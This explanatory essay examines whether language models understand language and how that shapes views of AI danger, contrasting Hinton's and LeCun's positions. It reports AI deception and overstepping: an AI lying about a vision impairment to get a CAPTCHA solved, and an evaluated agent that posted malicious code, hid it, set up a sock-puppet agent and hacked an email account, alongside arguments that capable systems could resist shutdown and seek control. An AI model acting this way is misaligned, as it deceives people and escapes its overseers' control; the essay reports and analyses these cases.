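# Whether language models understand, and what that implies about their danger

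## What "understanding" and "danger" mean in this dispute

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google in spring 2023 to warn about artificial intelligence. His old friend Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought the warnings were rubbish. In *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?* (2023), an interview published that June, Hinton told Harry Lambert that their disagreement depended entirely on whether ChatGPT understands what it is saying, and Hinton believed that it does.

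ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text. Philosophers and computer scientists have long asked whether such programs understand what they produce, and the question matters to AI safety because many people base their view of the risk on their answer. Some think that models understand and fear them for it. Among those who think that models understand nothing, some conclude that there is little to fear, while others worry about what happens when people trust a machine that does not know what it is talking about. Hinton treats understanding as a crux for risk, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the risk. According to Analytics India Magazine, he has urged researchers to reach a consensus on it as a step towards agreeing about AI more widely. Agreement is difficult partly because neither "understand" nor "dangerous" has a single meaning in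 this argument.

### How a language model works

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, where each list picks up information from the surrounding text. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both animals and sport, but if "baseball" appeared earlier, the layers can remove the association with animals. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

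The model's behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the model a passage, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The program repeats this across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, without anyone entering rules of grammar or facts about geography by hand.

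Some researchers think that this procedure already answers the question. Given the words "The capital city of the Netherlands is", a model will probably continue with "Amsterdam". The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that the user has in effect asked only which word is likely to follow. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) dispute this view in *Large Language Models*, arguing that as models get better at prediction, they come to represent grammar and relations of meaning that no one trained them to represent. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, in which the simple pressures to survive and reproduce led to territorial defence and social bonds. They also describe a study in which researchers traced the computation inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first got from Dallas to Texas and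 then from Texas to Austin. One traced prompt is far from enough to prove understanding, but it does show that a simple training goal does not guarantee simple processing.

Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions and good responses, on ratings from people who compare its outputs, and, for "reasoning" models, on problems that it works through in writing before it answers. This turns a predictor of web text into an assistant. To make an agent, developers add software that gives the model a goal and tools such as a browser or a code runner. The software carries out the commands the model writes and feeds the results back as text for the next step. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes agents as systems that can plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. Unlike a chatbot's mistake,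 an agent's mistake can do harm without a person acting on it.

### Four senses of understanding

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reviews the dispute. Mitchell and Krakauer write that, until a few years earlier, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed. Large language models ended that agreement, and a 2022 survey found language researchers almost evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand. One camp points to the quality of the models' conversation and their high scores on tests of language and reasoning. The other holds that text alone teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning.

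High test scores can mislead. BERT, an early Google model, came close to human performance on a test that asks which of two statements fits a given argument. Then a research group noticed that words such as "not" in the statements helped give the answer away. When the group altered the test to remove those cues, BERT did about as well as random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that there are many such shortcuts researchers haven't found, and that larger models are better at finding them. BERT is far smaller than current models, so its result is better evidence about tests than about those models.

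There are at least four answers to the question of what BERT lacked, and they correspond roughly to the accounts of understanding that *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes.

A system has behavioural understanding of a subject if it can reliably answer questions, explain and apply what it knows across the whole subject. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) define part of this mathematically in *Understanding Understanding*. They treat a subject as a set of questions, weighted by importance or by how often they come up, and score each answer from 0 to 1. A system understands the subject if its average score reaches a passing grade, such as 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer (one that scores 0). It can still make ordinary mistakes. It can also say "I don't know", which should score low as an answer to 1 + 1 but high as an answer to an open problem.

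The second condition is much harder to check. To have a 95 percent chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, a system must give such answers no more than about once in two thousand questions. A test of 1,000 random questions with no ridiculous answers is too short to establish that rate, but 10,000 is enough. Explanations reduce the number of questions needed, because a sound procedure for one multiplication also works for others, provided the system really follows it.

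Leyton-Brown and Shoham give an example of failure from November 2023. They told ChatGPT that event B took place during event A, and that event C began after A began and ended before B ended. They then asked whether B or C began first, which the facts don't settle. ChatGPT first gave the order B, C, A, which is impossible, and when challenged changed it to A, C, B, which is only one of the possible orders. They concluded that the models of 2024 did not understand any nontrivial subject, but under their definition every new model can be tested afresh.

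Other researchers care about what is inside the system. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of measurements and gets 83 percent of a test right. The other computes d = ½gt², ignores air resistance and gets 76 percent. Many people would still say the second program understands falling better, because it represents how distance depends on time and can handle a time missing from the table. For Mitchell and Krakauer, human understanding rests on causal concepts of this kind, which let people predict, ask what would have happened otherwise, and intervene. A world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to predict and plan. Researchers found signs of one in a language model trained on sequences of legal Othello moves when they were able to read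 the state of the board from its internal activity. Another system, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well without an accurate model of the city. The map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets.

Grounding is the connection of words to things through perception and action. Mitchell and Krakauer use the example of "tickle", which people understand because they have bodies. A model can use the word correctly but has only connected it to other words. People disagree about how direct the connection to things has to be. On one view that Chen and colleagues report, a model can refer to strawberries because it learned from people who wrote about them, some of whom had encountered real ones. Critics say a model would need senses and movement, or an intention to communicate.

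Finally, understanding may require conscious experience. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother says that her daughter, who is 13, has no idea what love is. The mother means that the girl has not yet felt love, not that she misuses the word. This sense of understanding is the hardest to test because there is no accepted way to measure experience, in machines or anything else.

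People who use "understanding" in different senses can agree on every fact about a system and still contradict each other about whether it understands. They might agree, for example, that its test scores are excellent, its world model is patchy, its contact with the world is second-hand and its experience is unknown. Judging that a model understands is also different from whether it does. Van Dijk and colleagues go further and treat even "real" understanding as something people attribute to one another because doing so helps them predict behaviour. They would ask when it is reasonable to attribute it to models too.

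People readily attribute understanding to machines. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple chatbot that fooled people into believing it understood them. The tendency to see understanding and agency in any machine with a trace of humanlike language is now called the ELIZA effect. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle challenged such attributions with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. By following the instructions, he produces correct answers to the questions he receives, but he understands none of it. Searle inferred that running a program can never be enough for understanding, in which case no behavioural test could establish it. The philosopher David Cole replied that a whole system might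 understand something that the part following the rules does not, just as a person might still understand English if each neuron in their head were conscious and thought only in Chinese.

Mitchell and Krakauer close with three questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in such systems at all? If not, do models form something like human concepts without physical experience, and does making them larger improve those concepts? And if they don't form such concepts, could statistical correlations on a vast scale produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, or abilities that humans do not have? The last question matters most for risk, because if the answer is yes, capability, meaning what a system can do regardless of how it works inside, would not require humanlike understanding.

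### Four kinds of danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. It places both unreliability and loss of control under malfunctions. That grouping is awkward for the argument about understanding, because people tend to fear loss of control from systems that understand a great deal and unreliability from systems that understand too little.

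Loss of control is harm from capable AI systems that people cannot stop from pursuing unintended ends. It requires both a capable system and a failure of alignment, the match between a system's aims and what its makers or users intend. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told Lambert that alignment can fail when developers try to write down a reward for the behaviour they want and the system finds loopholes.

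In misuse, a person intends the harm. ASIS International's *2026 international safety report* lists deepfakes, cyberattacks and biological or chemical risks as misuse. A model can do exactly what its user wants and still contribute to this kind of harm.

Harm from error occurs when someone relies on a system that is wrong. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *International AI safety report 2026*, names misleading information as its example of a malfunction. Such harm is more likely when people over-rely on a system, meaning they trust it more than its reliability warrants, and believing that the system understands encourages them to do so. Chen and colleagues use the example of the bar exam, on which GPT-4 could score in the top 10 percent. A high score from a law graduate is good evidence of wider legal competence, because in people the two usually go together.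 They may not go together in a model, so a client who assumes they do could be trusting it for the wrong reason.

Damage to public trust in text happens more slowly and is harder to trace to any one output. Readers have long been able to assume that someone wrote a fluent page and meant something by it. Tools that produce such pages cheaply and anonymously weaken that assumption, even when much of what they produce is true.

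### Five positions

The table lists five positions, each combining a view of understanding with a view of danger. Hinton and LeCun hold the first two. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus holds the third. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, he argues that models are unreliable because their understanding is superficial at best. Two others come close to the last position. Roger Grosse, a colleague of Hinton's at Toronto, told Lambert that whether powerful AI systems are conscious is irrelevant. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that AI could be highly dangerous even if it differs intrinsically from human minds.

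| Position | In one line | Danger mainly in view |
|---|---|---|
| Understands, so dangerous | A system that really understands could outthink people and take control from them. | Loss of control |
| Does not understand, so harmless | A system with no grasp of how the world works is too limited to take over. | Loss of control |
| Does not understand, so hazardous | Fluent systems that do not know what they are saying mislead the people who trust them. | Harm from error; damage to trust in text |
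| Understands, so safer | A system that grasps what people mean and value is less likely to do what nobody wanted. | Loss of control; harm from error |
| Makes no difference | The danger depends on what a system can do and how people use it, whether or not it understands. | Any of the four |

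## Geoffrey Hinton: models understand, so they are dangerous

Hinton's belief that ChatGPT understands what it says comes from a theory of word meaning he has held since the 1980s, but his fear of AI is much more recent. For decades he thought that brains were better than neural networks, the brain-inspired programs for which he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and that the networks would take a long time to catch up. So the theory alone can't explain his fear, and something else must have changed in early 2023.

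### Words as sets of features

When Hinton began his research in the 1970s, most people in AI thought intelligence was reasoning and tried to capture it in symbols and rules. Hinton thought this was a huge mistake. In his view, as Lambert recounts in the New Statesman interview, words are only a way of representing thoughts, and a thought itself is a pattern of activity across many neurons.

In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton told Mounk that the meaning of "cat" is a large set of active features, such as animate, hairy, about the size of a breadbox, and possibly domestic, with a neuron for each one. "Dog" activates many of the same features. In an interview with Jon Stewart, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton compared such sets to political coalitions and said that most of the neurons that fire for a spoon also fire for a fork.

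Overlap of this kind gives a system a sense of similarity without any rules. Hinton's example is a choice between two absurd claims, that all dogs are male and all cats female, or the reverse. He told Mounk that most men in his culture instantly find the first more natural. He thinks this is because their features for "dog" overlap more with those for "man", and their features for "cat" with those for "woman".

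A word's features also have to adjust to the surrounding words, as those of "bat" do when "baseball" comes earlier. On Hinton's account, a model would handle the unfinished sentence "The fisherman rowed to the bank and tied up the" roughly as follows.

1. "Bank" at first activates features of two different things. Some belong to a business (money, counters, staff) and others to the side of a river (earth, slope, water's edge).
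2. "Fisherman" and "rowed" bring in features such as water and boats. As the layers of the model combine these with "bank", the riverside features get stronger and the financial ones fade.
3. "Tied up" could describe mooring something or restraining someone. With water and boats already active, the features for mooring win.
4. The remaining features together make "boat" a likely next word.

If the sentence starts "The gunman walked into the bank and tied up the", the same process leads to "staff" or "cashier". The last six words before the gap are the same in both sentences, so a program that looked only at those words would make the same guess both times.

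When people say that a language model merely does statistics, Hinton contrasts it with a big table of phrases. The table would show that "chips" often follows "fish and", and he agrees that it would understand nothing. But he thinks a system can predict the next word really well only if it understands what the speaker is saying. His best example is a question followed by its answer, because a system that hasn't understood the question will predict the start of the answer poorly.

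The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor but less decisive for real models. These are very good but imperfect, and they can get some predictions right through shortcuts like the ones researchers found in BERT. To find out how much of a given model's success comes from rich features and how much from shortcuts, researchers have to look inside it or test it on unfamiliar cases.

### The family-tree network

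Hinton traces today's models to a tiny network that he described in *Nature* in 1986 with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. They trained it on part of a family tree, and it inferred relationships they had not given it. Suppose the training data include the facts that James is Charlotte's father and Colin is her brother, but not that James is Colin's father. To infer that missing fact, the network must have learned something general about how fathers and brothers relate.

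The network learned by backpropagation, which Hinton explained to Mounk with pictures of birds. A network starts with random connection strengths, and when shown a bird, it might give a 55 percent chance that the picture contains one. Backpropagation sends the error backwards through the network and uses calculus to work out, for every connection at once, whether strengthening or weakening it would help. With a billion connections, it would take far too long to change each one slightly in turn and check the effect on a few hundred pictures. Each round of backpropagation improves the answer only a little, perhaps from 55 percent to 55.001 percent.

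Hinton credits many people with inventing backpropagation. He and his colleagues showed that it could learn the meanings of words, and they thought at the time that they had more or less solved vision and language. The method was good enough to read the amounts on about a tenth of North American cheques, but it could not recognise ordinary objects in photographs. Hinton says it mainly lacked data and computing power, and needed about a million times more of each.

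The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983 and assumed, like most people in the field, that someone would have to explain the meanings of words to a machine. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983* (2026), Wright says he was wrong, because language models work out meanings for themselves without a dictionary. He doubts that even Hinton fully understood this at the time.

In the terms of the previous section, Hinton's theory is about internal representation, and he takes good prediction as the evidence for it. He does not think that understanding requires a body. When LeCun argued that a system has to act on the world to understand it, Hinton replied that this was "awfully tough on astrophysicists", who can't act on black holes. He did concede to Lambert that ChatGPT describes some parts of the world without understanding them, and that handling objects changes a person's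 understanding of them a great deal. He called consciousness a pre-scientific concept that he could do without. He said that people have no "inner theatre" in which they watch a picnic when asked to imagine one, and that understanding is just a system updating what it knows.

### What changed in early 2023

In 2015 Hinton suggested that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. He already believed, and told the *New Yorker* that year, that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, but the problem seemed to be one for a later generation. In May 2023 he told an audience in Cambridge that he had suddenly changed his mind a few months earlier.

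He gave two reasons for the change. One was that the models had started to look as if they understood. At a talk in October 2023, he attributed his alarm to the rapid advances in language models, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. MIT Sloan reported him saying that models like GPT-4 were beginning to do commonsense reasoning. He was also struck by how quickly they learned. Neural networks had always needed far more examples than people do, but GPT-4, once trained, could pick up new things very fast, as Fortune (2023) reported that May. Hinton compared it to a professional physicist, who can absorb a new experimental result much more quickly than a school student.

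The other reason is hardware. In Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, Hinton says he became scared while trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts. An analog computer calculates with the physical properties of its own parts, which can save a lot of energy. But no two machines are quite alike, so connection strengths that work in one won't work properly in another. Brains have the same limitation. Digital computers use much more power, but any number of them can run exactly the same model.

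Identical copies of a model can pool what they learn. If a thousand copies each train on a different part of a library, the system can average the changes that each copy works out for its connections, and every copy then benefits from the whole library. Hinton contrasts this with a person who has learned a lot of quantum mechanics and can teach it to a friend only through a long and painful explanation. He has often said that digital copies can share trillions of bits a second, while people manage only about ten. His figures for connections help explain the gap, since a full exchange of changes in a model with a trillion connections involves about a trillion numbers, while a sentence of conversation has perhaps twenty words.

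He uses the same figures to argue that digital systems may be better than brains at learning as well as at sharing knowledge. He told Lambert that ChatGPT has about one trillion connections and the human brain has 100 trillion, of which at least ten trillion store knowledge. Yet he thinks the models know a thousand times as much as a person. Taken literally, the models would hold 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain, or 10,000 times if only the ten trillion count.

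These ratios can't be exact, because knowledge has no unit of measurement. Hinton seems to mean breadth, since he told Stewart in October 2025 that a friend who knew a subject well would probably still be a bit better at it than a model. He also gave Mounk a reason why the comparison might be uneven. A person lives for about two billion seconds, so the brain has about 50,000 connections for every second of experience. The largest models have only about a trillion connections and train on trillions of examples. Backpropagation is good at packing a lot of experience into few connections, while the brain has many connections and must learn from very little experience. On that description, models and brains solve different problems, so it is hard to say which learns better.

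Hinton told MIT Sloan that whatever one model learns, all the others know. This describes training much better than it describes ordinary use. Copies pool what they learn while developers are training a model, but during use the connection strengths usually stay fixed, so new information from one user does not spread to every other copy.

The digital advantage seems to have alarmed Hinton more than the idea that models understand. He had believed for decades that networks could learn meanings, and that had not frightened him. In 2023 he gave up the belief that brains were better, which he told Ben Lazarus of the *Spectator* he had held for 49 of his 50 years of work. He told Lambert he had always expected AI to catch up with the brain, but was surprised by how quickly it might overtake it. His argument still depends on both reasons, because if models did not understand anything, the copies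 would be pooling something much less worrying than knowledge. That may be why he told Lambert that his disagreement with LeCun came down to understanding.

In February 2023, before he went public with his concerns, Hinton emailed his colleague Roger Grosse that there was a good chance of "ending humanity in the next 20 years". Grosse and others encouraged him to speak out. He left Google partly to do so, although he has pointed out that he was 75 and had decided to retire anyway.

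### From understanding to loss of control

Hinton's interviews contain the steps of an argument that runs from prediction to catastrophe. Put together, they look like this:

1. A system can predict text really well only if it understands the text.
2. Language models predict text really well, so they understand it, in much the same way that people do.
3. Digital models can pool what their copies learn, so they will come to understand more than any person does.
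4. A system that understands much more than people can outwit them, and can persuade them not to switch it off.
5. **Further premise about goals:** such a system will want things that conflict with what people want, or will seek control as a means to the goals that people give it.
6. Therefore such a system may take control from people, who may not be able to get it back.

The fourth step depends heavily on manipulation. Hinton told *60 Minutes* that AI systems would be very good at convincing people because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from Machiavelli (Fortune, October 2023). Wright adds some evidence from standard tests of the ability to work out what other people think and feel. GPT-3 answered 40 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95 percent, though nobody had set out to build in that ability. These scores may partly reflect familiarity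 with well-known tests, but Wright also describes an experiment in which an AI deceived a real person. It hired a worker online to solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment.

None of this establishes the premise about goals, because a system could understand people perfectly and have no wish to do anything about them. Lambert raised a similar objection with Hinton, suggesting that he was attributing motives to the models that nobody knew they had. Hinton agreed that nobody knew what their motives were, if they had any, but said that they would try to get more control to achieve the goals people set them. The investor Marc Andreessen rejected the whole idea in June 2023, saying that AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it will not come alive any more than a toaster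 will.

Andreessen's reply works only if having a goal requires being alive, and Hinton's version of the premise doesn't assume that. An agent told to increase a company's sales would do better with a larger budget, access to more accounts, and nobody able to cancel the project. Its instructions mention none of these things, but an agent that plans well could arrive at all of them. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’* (Taylor, 2023) reports that Hinton was already warning in May 2023 that AI might set itself objectives such as gaining power. Understanding makes such a plan possible, because the agent has to see that control would be useful. Whether it would carry out the plan also depends on how developers trained it and what they allow it to do.

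Hinton sometimes goes further and suggests that models could have genuine desires. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the abstract of a talk at MIT, he promises to speculate about why the public isn't more afraid of an AI takeover. He singles out two ideas he considers wrong: that language models are "stochastic parrots", programs that string words together by probability without understanding them, and that AI systems cannot have subjective experience, emotions or genuine desires. If he is right about desires, the premise about goals becomes easier to believe, but this claim is much more contested than the one his argument needs.

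### Objections from Cowen, Ball and Frosst

Writing in Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen says he thinks Hinton's theory of mind is wrong and doesn't help his case that AI is dangerous. He reads Hinton as basing the risk on there being no deep difference between people and AI systems. Cowen is sure that people have an inner theatre of some kind, even if they can't see clearly into it and it doesn't control what they do. But he asks why dangerous scenarios should be any harder to imagine if AI systems lack one.

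Cowen is right about the logic. Deleting "in much the same way that people do" from the second premise leaves the rest of the argument intact, because outwitting people requires ability, not a similar mind. One could also replace "understands" with "can do" throughout. Hinton would probably not mind much, since Lambert describes his concern as capability, not sentience. The claim about understanding is still useful for answering people who think that a text predictor must soon reach its limits, because evidence that models understand is evidence about how capable later models could become.

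Cowen also complained about the use of authority. People worried about AI risk had been issuing one-sentence statements with famous signatures, and Hinton was an influential signatory of the latest one. Cowen thought it fair to ask what the signatories actually believed.

The science writer Philip Ball, whom Cowen quotes, objects to comparing models with people. He was taken aback that Hinton seemed to see only a difference of scale between deep learning and the human mind, and could not understand why anyone would be convinced that all intelligence must be heading towards the human kind. Cognitive scientists, he said, do not think about human cognition in that way. His objection counts against Hinton's second premise, which moves from "models understand" to "models understand as we do". It is less fair to Hinton's view as a whole, because Hinton told Mounk that how similarly brains and language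 models learn is a huge open question, perhaps the most important in neuroscience, and that the brain may well use a different method from backpropagation.

*Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* (Kalvapalle, 2025) describes a June 2025 lecture at the University of Toronto in which Hinton argued that language models understand language and have subjective experiences. Nick Frosst, a former protégé of Hinton's who co-founded the AI company Cohere, disagreed with him in the discussion that followed. Hinton put the models "quite close" to people in consciousness, while Frosst put them somewhere between a rock and a tree. Frosst agreed that safety was important but disputed how large the risks were and what form they would take.

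Hinton attributes more to the models than Frosst does, and also fears them more. The first disagreement need not cause the second, because their argument on stage was largely about consciousness, which does not appear in any of the six steps above. Frosst could have granted that models are conscious and still doubted that they would seek control. He could also have kept his comparison with a rock and a tree and still worried about agents that steal passwords, one of the dangers Hinton raised that day.

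In June 2023 Hinton talked with Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who opposed the call for a pause in AI development. According to Analytics India Magazine, they discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus like the one climate scientists reached about climate change. Such a consensus would be hard to reach on whether models understand, because AI researchers have no agreed measurement of understanding, while climate scientists had measurements they could all check. AI researchers have a better chance of agreeing about what models can do and how agents behave when given a goal.

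### Hinton's position in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, Hinton was mostly emphasizing AI systems' goals. In September, the month he addressed a briefing for US senators, he warned that AI could come to want to get rid of people even without a bad actor, because it might derive subgoals that led to that. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reported him saying that the systems' main concern was to achieve whatever goal they had been given, not human well-being.

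The same month, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity had no basis in science. Hinton told the *Guardian* in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Huang has a point about where the number comes from, since Hinton himself calls such figures gut feelings and says there is no really good way to estimate them (Digital Watch, *Are we creating alien beings?*). The bus comparison can hold without a precise estimate, but only if the true risk is somewhere near his guess.

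In the *Guardian* interview Hinton said that people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. He had already called AI a completely different form of intelligence in May 2023, so the phrase need not be a retreat from his claim that models understand much as people do. The evidence he cited had changed more. He said that people had dismissed rogue AI agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction a few years earlier, and that this had now happened. On the day the interview appeared, he and Yoshua Bengio joined hundreds of other scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack and to record containment failures.

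He stated the premise about goals most plainly at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. The main problem, he said, is that a system can be intelligent without "wanting what we want". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he shared the stage with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Hinton said that getting a system to produce answers people like does not ensure that it pursues the goals they intended. A system trained for high ratings learns what earns them, which can differ from what the raters hoped to encourage.

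Christiano, who told the audience that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid what it had done and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked a maintainer's email. This is much closer to the fifth step of the argument than anything Hinton could point to in 2023. The evaluators had set the challenge, and the agent came up with the deception to complete it. Planning the deception also took some grasp, at least in the behavioural sense, of what would persuade the maintainers.

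Later that month Hinton told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was a significant chance of AI exterminating humanity. He said a superintelligent system could easily get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle to its goals. He thought people could still do a lot to prevent this, but were putting far too little effort into working out how to share the planet with such a system.

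## Yann LeCun: models do not understand the world, so fear is premature

Yann LeCun is the only one of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award who isn't deeply worried about AI. In autumn 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He thinks that language models understand too little of the physical world to threaten humanity, and that engineers will be able to give safe goals to the later machines that do understand it.

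### What language models lack

LeCun has argued from the models' lack of understanding in many talks and interviews. The steps are:

1. Text contains too little information about the physical world.
2. A system that learns mostly from text therefore has no reliable world model. It also lacks lasting memory and can't properly reason or plan.
3. A system with these gaps cannot take control from people.
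4. So language models do not threaten humanity, and it is too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe.

LeCun supports the claim that models do not understand the world by comparing them with children. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation from spring 2023, he told Andrew Ng that language models had trained on about a trillion words. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 22,000 years to read that much, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

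These comparisons show that models learn inefficiently and unlike children. They are much weaker evidence about what a model knows after training, since an inefficient learner might still learn a lot from 22,000 years of reading. People blind from birth also understand the physical world well, although they take in far less data than sighted people.

LeCun's best-known comparison for the second step is with a cat. In October 2024, TechSpot reported that he had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI becoming smart enough to threaten humanity was "complete B.S." He said that language models lacked persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, and were not as smart as a house cat. He repeated the comparison that month in a lecture at Columbia University, described in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*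 (Currin, 2024).

LeCun argues that people mistake fluency for intelligence because the two usually go together in humans. A cat can judge whether it will reach a shelf if it jumps, even though it can't follow a sentence about one. The comparison is a good answer to someone who thinks ChatGPT must be intelligent because it talks well.

It is weaker as a reason not to worry. Unlike a cat, a model can write code and send email, and it doesn't need to know how to jump to do so. LeCun himself often points out that machines do well at some things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things any 10-year-old can do, such as clearing the dinner table. If breaking into computers and persuading people turn out to be easy for machines, a system could be dangerous long before it can clear a table. The third step is therefore the weakest part of the argument.

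Even if every step of LeCun's argument holds, it applies only to machines like today's. LeCun told Ng there was "no question" that machines would match or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. He thought it was premature to discuss their safety, which he compared to trying to design seat belts for a car that doesn't exist.

### Machines that predict what their actions will do

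LeCun ran AI research at Meta for 12 years, then left to found AMI Labs, for which he reportedly raised $1 billion. The company is trying to build the world models that he thinks language models lack. At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he described a system that uses the present state of the world and an action it might perform to predict the resulting state (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

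In symbols, the system learns a function P such that s′ = P(s, a), where s is the present state, a is a possible action and s′ is the predicted state afterwards. By applying P again to each result, the system can predict where a series of actions would lead and choose one that reaches its goal. A robot clearing a table might consider pulling the tablecloth, predict that the glasses would fall, and carry the glasses away first. It could do this without having been shown that particular table beforehand.

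A video of a street contains thousands of moving leaves, and a program that generates the next frame has to guess at all of them. 김 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "차세대 AI는 실세계 이해해야…韓 연구 협력 확장* that LeCun said in Seoul that training had to move away from generating the next word or video frame. AMI Labs uses the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which converts what the system sees into a compact list of numbers and trains the system to predict the next list instead of the next picture. The list can leave out the leaves and keep the direction of an approaching car.

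### Goals and guardrails

LeCun gave another reason for not worrying in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. They argued that a system has to want to dominate before it will try. Humans have that motive because they are a social species, they wrote, but AI systems wouldn't have it unless somebody gave it to them, and designers could make them submissive instead. LeCun told Ng it was very unlikely that people would be smart enough to build superintelligent machines but not smart enough to give them good objectives.

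In the systems LeCun wants to build, a guardrail would be a condition that a plan's predicted outcome must meet. The robot would reject any plan that it predicted would break glass or injure someone, however quickly the plan cleared the table. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the Seoul meeting, he said that fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can't fully control a language model, but that future systems could check safety constraints this way before acting. He admitted that this would not be simple, but considered it an engineering problem.

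LeCun therefore argues that language models are too weak to take over because they lack understanding, but that understanding would let future machines stay within their limits. He asked the Seoul audience how anyone could make sure that a system acts safely if it can't predict the consequences of its actions.

If LeCun is right about guardrails, the long-term danger is small whether or not today's models understand anything. If he is wrong, their lack of understanding only postpones the danger, and his own company is trying to build systems that do understand. The claim about understanding affects how much time there is to get guardrails right, but it isn't evidence that they will work.

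There are good reasons to doubt that guardrails will be as straightforward as LeCun suggests. On Hinton's premise about goals, a system needs no motive to dominate and may seek control simply because it is useful for some other task. Designers would have to anticipate that and forbid it in a form that the system can't get around, which is the problem of loopholes that Bengio described. A guardrail of this kind also depends on the predictions it checks, so a harmful plan will pass if the world model wrongly predicts that its outcome will be harmless. It is also rather early to be confident that guardrails will work if it is too early to design them.

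LeCun defended his view before a large audience at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. He and Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the review of the understanding debate, opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark supported it. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion, and afterwards 64 percent did. LeCun and Mitchell won because the contest goes to the side that gains votes, though most of the audience still disagreed with them. The shift was small, and the vote doesn't show whether it came from doubts about what models understand, confidence in engineers or something else.

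### Board games, taxis and planets

Experiments can partly answer whether a system can learn a world model by predicting sequences. Researchers can test this when they know the true world exactly, as in a board game. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found signs of a world model in the Othello program using a probe, a much simpler program that learns to read the board from the model's internal activity. Another researcher later did something similar with chess. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not be using it.

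Another common test counts how often a model's next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how misleading this can be. In a version of Connect Four with a board 1,000 rows high, players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, although it does not track the board.

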